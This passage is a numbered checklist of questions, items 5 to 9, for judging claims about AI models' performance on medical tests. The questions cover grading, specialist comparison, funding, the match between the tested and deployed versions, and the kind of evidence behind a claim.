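5. Who marked the answers? If it was an automatic grader, what share of the dangerous errors did it catch?
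6. Did specialists in the same field take the test with the same information?
7. Who paid for the test, and did any of the tested models help to write or select the questions?
8. Is the tested version the one on offer, with the same settings and access to the same documents?
9. Did the study use stored cases, local records, doctors working with the model or patients' outcomes? Don't accept a claim about one on evidence from another.
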